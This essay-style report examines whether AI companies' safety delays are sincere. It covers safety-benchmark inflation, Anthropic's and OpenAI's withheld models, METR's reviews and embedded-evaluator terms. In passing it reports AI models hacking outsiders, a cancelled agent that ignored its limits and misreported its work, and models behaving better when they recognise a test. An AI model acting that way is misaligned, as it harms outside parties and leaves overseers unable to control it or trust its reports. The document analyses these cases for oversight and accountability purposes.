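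In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was now giving some testers only days to assess a model, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI said automated tests had made the work more efficient. That is probably true, and the length of a test is a poor measure of its quality. But a person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers had found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing.

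Some models also launched without a published safety report. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its first safety document about three weeks later, saying the launch had been experimental. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a report on it in August. When a report is late, outsiders can't object until people are already using the model, even if the tests were done on time.

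Companies can also overstate how much safer their models have become. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether popular measures of AI safety recorded anything beyond general ability. The researchers collected dozens of language models' scores on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, and used principal component analysis to combine them into a single ability score for each model. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety test matched their ranking on ability.

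Scores on many safety tests were closely correlated with models' ability, including scores on a well-known test of truthfulness and another of how well a chatbot's answers satisfy people. A company could therefore build a more capable model, do no extra safety work and still announce a better safety score, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". Measures of bias, however, had little connection with ability, and more capable models were more dangerous on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons.

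Suppose a company's new model scores 80% for truthfulness and its predecessor scored 60%. If models as capable as the new one typically score 78%, only two of the 20 points suggest special effort. Users still benefit from all 20, because a model that makes fewer false statements is more useful, whatever the cause. The finding concerns who deserves credit and whether the same effort would reduce dangers that grow with ability. It is based on models and tests from 2024, so today's results might differ.

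In 2026 the charge of hypocrisy has focused on Anthropic, because it talks most about caution. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Calvin's list of nine complaints, which include deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and the end of the company's commitment to pause. Calvin also cites a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that incidents of Claude hacking outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", a statement it later retracted.

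Amodei replied with a list of actions from the past year that he said had helped safety and cost his company money. The list includes the delay of Mythos, strict filters on biology, support for SB 53 and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. He agreed that Anthropic could have handled the letter and the draft bill better, but treated the spending as ordinary business and defended the policy changes as necessary flexibility. Mowshowitz accepts that the listed actions were costly, and thinks other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic's decisions in several cases, in ways the public may not see.

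Both lists can be accurate. A company that races to build powerful AI and also delays some of it would have this record. Amodei openly defends that combination as his strategy, so Calvin's complaints are better evidence that the strategy is dangerous than that Amodei doesn't believe in it.

### How can an outsider test a company's sincerity?

Outsiders can't know what a company's executives privately think, but they can use four questions to distinguish between some of the explanations for a delay. Did the developer give up revenue? Did it show the danger to people who had no reason to exaggerate it? Did it release the model after adding safeguards, or after gaining computing capacity? And did it keep to its standard when that went against its interests?

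| Question | GPT-2, 2019 | Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Astra, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue given up | Almost none, because OpenAI wasn't selling the model | Unclear; little if Anthropic had no spare chips | Probably some, along with paused training and costly monitoring |
| Danger shown to others | In part; partners studied the model but OpenAI found little misuse | Yes; software makers confirmed and repaired real flaws | In part; OpenAI ran the main hacking tests, but the July break-in had an outside victim |
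| What came before release | Research on misuse and detection | New filters, and perhaps more chips | New safeguards and monitoring |
| Standard kept when it hurt | Kept to a slow schedule after others had released larger models | Had no written rule, but kept waiting after a rival launched | Released two days after the Critical rating; later cancelled GPT-6.1 |

Giving up revenue is useful evidence that a safety warning is sincere, because a company that only wanted attention would rather issue the warning and still sell the model. That evidence is missing for GPT-2, since OpenAI had no sales to lose. The 2019 decision therefore fits a publicity motive about as well as a sincere one, and the strongest evidence for sincerity is what OpenAI did afterwards. It spent nine months on studies and published results showing that the danger was smaller than it had feared, and a company that wanted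 only headlines had little reason to do either.

Mythos Preview does best on the second question. Besides the flaws in OpenBSD and FFmpeg, The Decoder describes how the model built a working attack, without human help, on a 17-year-old flaw in the file-sharing system of FreeBSD, another operating system. The maintainers of such software can check whether a flaw exists, and they gain nothing by flattering Anthropic. Some had also noticed independently that AI-written security reports were getting better. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux kernel, said the reports had been obviously wrong until, about a month before, "the world switched". Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, was spending hours a day on them.

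These developers could confirm individual flaws and the general trend, but not Anthropic's claim to have found thousands. Understanding AI reports that 99% of the flaws had no patch at the time of the announcement, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. A company would keep those details secret whether its count was honest or inflated. This problem lessens over time, because a company can publish a flaw once most users have installed the patch.

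The evidence about Mythos fits both a safety explanation and a shortage of computing power. Fable 5 arrived with filters that Anthropic had said it needed, which supports the safety explanation. But by early April the company had also announced deals for more computing power. Knowing when those chips came into use, and how many Fable 5 needed, could largely settle the matter for an outsider. Anthropic's continued restriction of Mythos 5 is better evidence, because only the safety explanation predicts that the company would sell one version of a model freely and hold back the other for its hacking ability.

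Anthropic's standard faced a competitive test within weeks, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in late April. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview for more than six weeks after that. A company using a danger warning to attract customers would have had good reason to end the delay once those customers could go elsewhere. But a company short of chips would have kept waiting, so the delay is evidence against the charge that Anthropic sought publicity, but not against the charge that it lacked computing power.

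OpenAI's record with Astra is mixed. It slowed the model before it was sure of the danger, although no rule clearly required it to. It then decided that the safeguards were sufficient at almost the same moment as it confirmed the highest rating in its framework. This timing gives a sceptic only weak evidence that the launch date drove the finding. OpenAI had spent the previous 25 days on those safeguards, so the two events would have come close together either way.

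The cancellation of GPT-6.1 is the clearest sacrifice, since OpenAI gave up a finished model that was better than its predecessors at difficult tasks. But a company worried only about its reputation might have made the same choice, because users would quickly have noticed an agent that ignored its limits and misreported its work. Holding back a profitable model would be stronger evidence of sincerity if the fault posed little risk to the developer's reputation because customers couldn't see it and journalists wouldn't understand it. One example is a small drop in how reliably monitors can read a model's reasoning.

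### Why mixed motives are likely

Hundreds of people may influence a decision to delay, and they may have different reasons. The safety team may fear an attack, the engineers may know that there aren't enough chips, and the lawyers may be worried about the next lawsuit. The developer then announces whichever reason sounds best, so the announcement can be true and still omit the decisive reason.

Safety can also be good for business, even when it looks expensive. Axios attributes Anthropic's rapid growth partly to its reputation for discipline. The company's clash with the Pentagon in early 2026 helped cause a surge in use that briefly took Claude to the top of Apple's US app store. Amodei includes the clash in his list of sacrifices, and it may have been one at the time, because he couldn't have been sure how customers would react.

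People also tend to believe what suits them. An employee who owns shares may sincerely conclude that the world needs their company to stay in the lead, and a researcher whose career depends on a danger being taken seriously may just as sincerely overrate it. Their arguments still need to be checked, even if there is evidence that they are sincere.

A danger can be real even if the company warning of it has a bad motive. Companies that sell smoke alarms profit from fear of fire, but fire is still dangerous. The motive does make the company's warning less informative. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a withheld model is dangerous. If the company would announce a danger whether or not there was one, the announcement carries no information, and the outsider's estimate should stay at 30%, not drop to zero. If the company is twice as likely to announce a danger when there is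 one, say 90% of the time against 45%, the estimate should rise to about 46% (0.27 out of 0.585).

Good motives don't prove that a risk is real either. OpenAI may well have been sincere about GPT-2, but the harm it feared didn't appear in the way it expected. The danger of a working browser attack doesn't depend on who announced it or why, so evidence that other people can check matters far more than judging anyone's character.

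### What can independent evaluators see?

An evaluator with access to a company's private records can check statements that the public has to take on trust. The nonprofit METR has done this most often for Anthropic, although it once said, in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight.

METR's work before a launch has sometimes been limited. For its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could edit METR's summary before publishing it in the model's system card, though METR approved the final text. The summary may be accurate, but readers can't tell what an unedited version would have contained.

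In October 2026 METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a longer review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

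Anthropic had the right to veto that review and to redact any part of it. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, it did neither, and they changed none of their conclusions after showing the company a draft. This is some evidence of good faith, since the review criticised a document Anthropic had used to justify its decisions. But it doesn't show how Anthropic would treat a review that found the risk to be high.

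For judging motives, the most useful part of such reviews is the comparison between what a company publishes and what it knows. Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was "not yet" speeding up its research by a factor of 2, which was the threshold, but added in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

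Both differences made the company's position look better in public, though there may be innocent reasons for them. Examples of how monitoring failed could help someone evade it, and Anthropic's central estimate was slightly below 2. But the sentence about exceeding 2 contained no technical secret a competitor could use, so its omission is harder to explain.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Testing a finished model also misses much of what matters. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a test of the final version couldn't have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because it happened earlier in development. A model may also recognise a test and behave better during it, and many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model.

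Anthropic therefore promised in September 2026 to let evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work there with "employee-like access". Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it shows the evidence to evaluators who can publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace in its offices. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

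The rights to publish differ considerably, as the terms of three of these arrangements show. Anthropic's terms come from its own announcement and from Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). The terms of the other two come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Arrangement | Access | What the evaluator may publish | What the company controls |
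|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | Its conclusions, without a veto | Narrow redactions of sensitive information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, on agreed topics | Two reports, and an account of the limits on its work | Redactions of confidential information; confirmation of what employees say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models | A report on released models only | Which staff take part, any extra access, and redactions |

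A developer's right to redact an outside assessment can matter more than a right to veto it. Anthropic had no veto over METR's November assessment of AI-driven research at the company, but redactions hid most of the assessment's best evidence. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to move faster.

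McCandlish's explanation is an example of mixed motives, because keeping a research method secret protects Anthropic's business and may also slow a dangerous race. The redactions would look the same whichever motive was behind them. As one safeguard, METR can tell readers when a redaction affects its conclusions, and Apollo Research and Transluce have similar rights. Apollo Research also says that OpenAI may not remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

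Some researchers think OpenAI's programme falls well short of what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objects that the assessors have narrow tasks and can't read the company's internal Slack messages. Only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees, and Apollo Research has to involve OpenAI before it can talk substantively with anyone the company hasn't approved. Von Arx thinks these conversations matter because employees can tell evaluators what they have missed.

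OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that the terms don't meet Altman's pledge. He also thinks Goodfire, whose findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, is doing something closer to contract work.

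The independence of the evaluators is also in dispute. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. It accepts no cash from AI companies but uses their models for free. Gyges adds that some of METR's funding can be traced to donors who have invested in Anthropic, and that its roughly 35 employees can't monitor a company with thousands. Gyges considers METR's close ties to Anthropic the most serious problem, and thinks they make Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors misleading. Gyges's lesser objection is that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

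Gyges is right that Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor, and the supervisor can order it to change. The charge that friendship and funding have made METR useless is weaker, because METR has twice contradicted Anthropic in public, first over the February report and then over whether Anthropic's models had crossed the research threshold. But METR agreed that the overall risk was low in both of its reviews of the August report, so nobody has yet seen what would happen if it disagreed with Anthropic about whether to go ahead.

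Greater independence wouldn't solve every problem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that people are discussing AI audits before the science is ready to support them. An accountant can check a company's books against settled rules, but researchers have no agreed method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and companies seldom make claims precise enough to verify. Cotra therefore wants the evidence to be public, so that more people can argue about what it means. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, similarly holds that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

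The existing agreements are least helpful for judging a delay while it is happening, because a withheld model is still an internal one. Transluce will examine at least one internal model at OpenAI but is not allowed to publish anything about it before its release. Its complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could then compare the company's public reason for a delay with the evidence. If OpenAI cancelled the model, the public might never see Transluce's results.
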